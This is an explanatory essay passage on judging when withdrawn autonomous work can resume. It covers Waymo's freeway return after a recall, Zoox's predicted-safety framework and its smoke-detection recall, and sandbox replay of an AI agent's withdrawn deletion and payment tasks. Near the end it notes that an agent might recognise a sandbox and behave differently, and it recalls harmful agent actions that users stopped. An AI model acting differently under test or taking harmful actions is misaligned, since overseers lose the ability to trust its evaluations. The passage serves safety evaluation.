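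The public return was gradual. Holt reported that riders had to join an interest list and wait for approval. During the pause, some had said on social media that they were switching to services such as Uber, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall*. A company that is losing customers has a reason to come back early, so limits set in advance become more valuable.

Neither the filings nor the announcement of the return gave:

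- the number of freeway miles or work zones in the tests, and whether a supervisor was in the car
- the results of any simulations
- the standard that the software had to meet
- the rate of closed-lane entries before and after the repair
- the number of new entries that would stop the service again

Waymo may have had all of this internally. But outsiders couldn't judge whether the return was justified, and NHTSA's recall form has no field for test results.

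Passengers returned on July 29, and if the first entry after that was on October 1, Waymo had gone 64 days without one. By the method of Bishop and colleagues, someone who was 50% sure the repair had worked could then have been 95% confident of another 13 days without an entry, or of only about six if freeway service had grown steadily from nothing. A limit of one entry would have halted the service on October 1, almost six weeks before California did. One may be too strict for thousands of cars, but a published limit of three or four would also have started the argument earlier.

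### Zoox's predicted rates

In August 2026, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, published a framework for assessing safety without a long driving record. It covers hardware, software and operations together (Zoox, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026), the company adds up the risks from all three and predicts how many miles its cars will drive per collision, injury or death. Safety-relevant software has to pass this check before release.

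According to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), Zoox compares the prediction with human crash data, adjusted to match the roads and conditions where its cars drive, and aims to be "significantly safer". It then checks the prediction against its real driving, about 3 million miles so far, and says this gives it quite high confidence.

This approach is useful for withdrawn work because a company can predict how safely its cars will drive on a freeway before any of them return to it, which a driving record can't show. The company also has to commit to a number that later driving could prove wrong.

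Three million miles can test only part of the prediction. At the human rates that Waymo uses for its own cities, human drivers would have about 11 injury crashes over that distance, 0.6 serious-injury crashes and far fewer deaths. Zoox could learn whether its injury prediction was badly wrong, but its predictions for serious injuries and deaths rest almost entirely on analysis. Axios cautions that publishing the framework doesn't prove the cars are safe, since the method is Zoox's own.

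An analysis can also omit hazards that nobody has thought of, or underestimate known ones. Three weeks before publication, Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis. It reported to NHTSA (2026) that the software might not detect heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes. That software had been on public roads since April 23. Driving into smoke may be rare enough to change Zoox's total very little, so the recall doesn't show that the total was wrong. But it suggests that a predicted total should come with a list of the situations it includes, so that an evaluator can check whether the withdrawn work is among them.

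### Replaying withdrawn tasks in a sandbox

AI agents are easier to test than cars because a developer can copy the environment they work in. The developer of the agent that lost permission to delete files and send payments can set up a sandbox, an isolated environment with copied files and a fake payment service. The developer then gives the repaired agent the tasks that users requested before it lost those permissions. Afterwards, a program or a person checks whether the agent deleted any wrong files and where the money would have gone.

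Sandbox testing is also faster. The agent used to cause harm in 2% of these tasks. To show that the rate is now below 0.1%, the same as for routine tasks, the developer needs 3,000 tasks without harm. That is three months of requests at the old volume, but a sandbox can run them in a day or so. If one task causes harm, Littlewood and Wright's method raises the total to about 4,700.

These have to be different tasks. If the developer runs 100 tasks 30 times each, it gets 3,000 results, but a task that the agent handles correctly once will probably go well the other 29 times too. In the worst case, the 3,000 results are no more informative than 100, and the upper limit is 3% instead of 0.1%. To allow for this, *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks in workplace agents, calculates its confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing tasks at random from a set of 76 and including every test case derived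 from each task drawn.

*AgentS4D* also separates conclusive runs from inconclusive ones. If the agent stalls before the dangerous step, the run is no evidence that the agent would have deleted the right files.

Testing with old requests in a sandbox can also give misleading results. Users may request bigger jobs than before once deletion is restored, and a fake payment service may accept an order that a real bank would question. An agent might recognise the sandbox and behave differently in it. The developer can check for some of these problems by letting the agent propose real deletions and payments, with a person approving each one.

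There, as with Waymo's supervised miles, an evaluator who wants to know whether the agent can work alone has to count the harmful actions that users stopped. In the earlier example, that means counting all 20 harmful actions, including the 15 that users caught before they happened.
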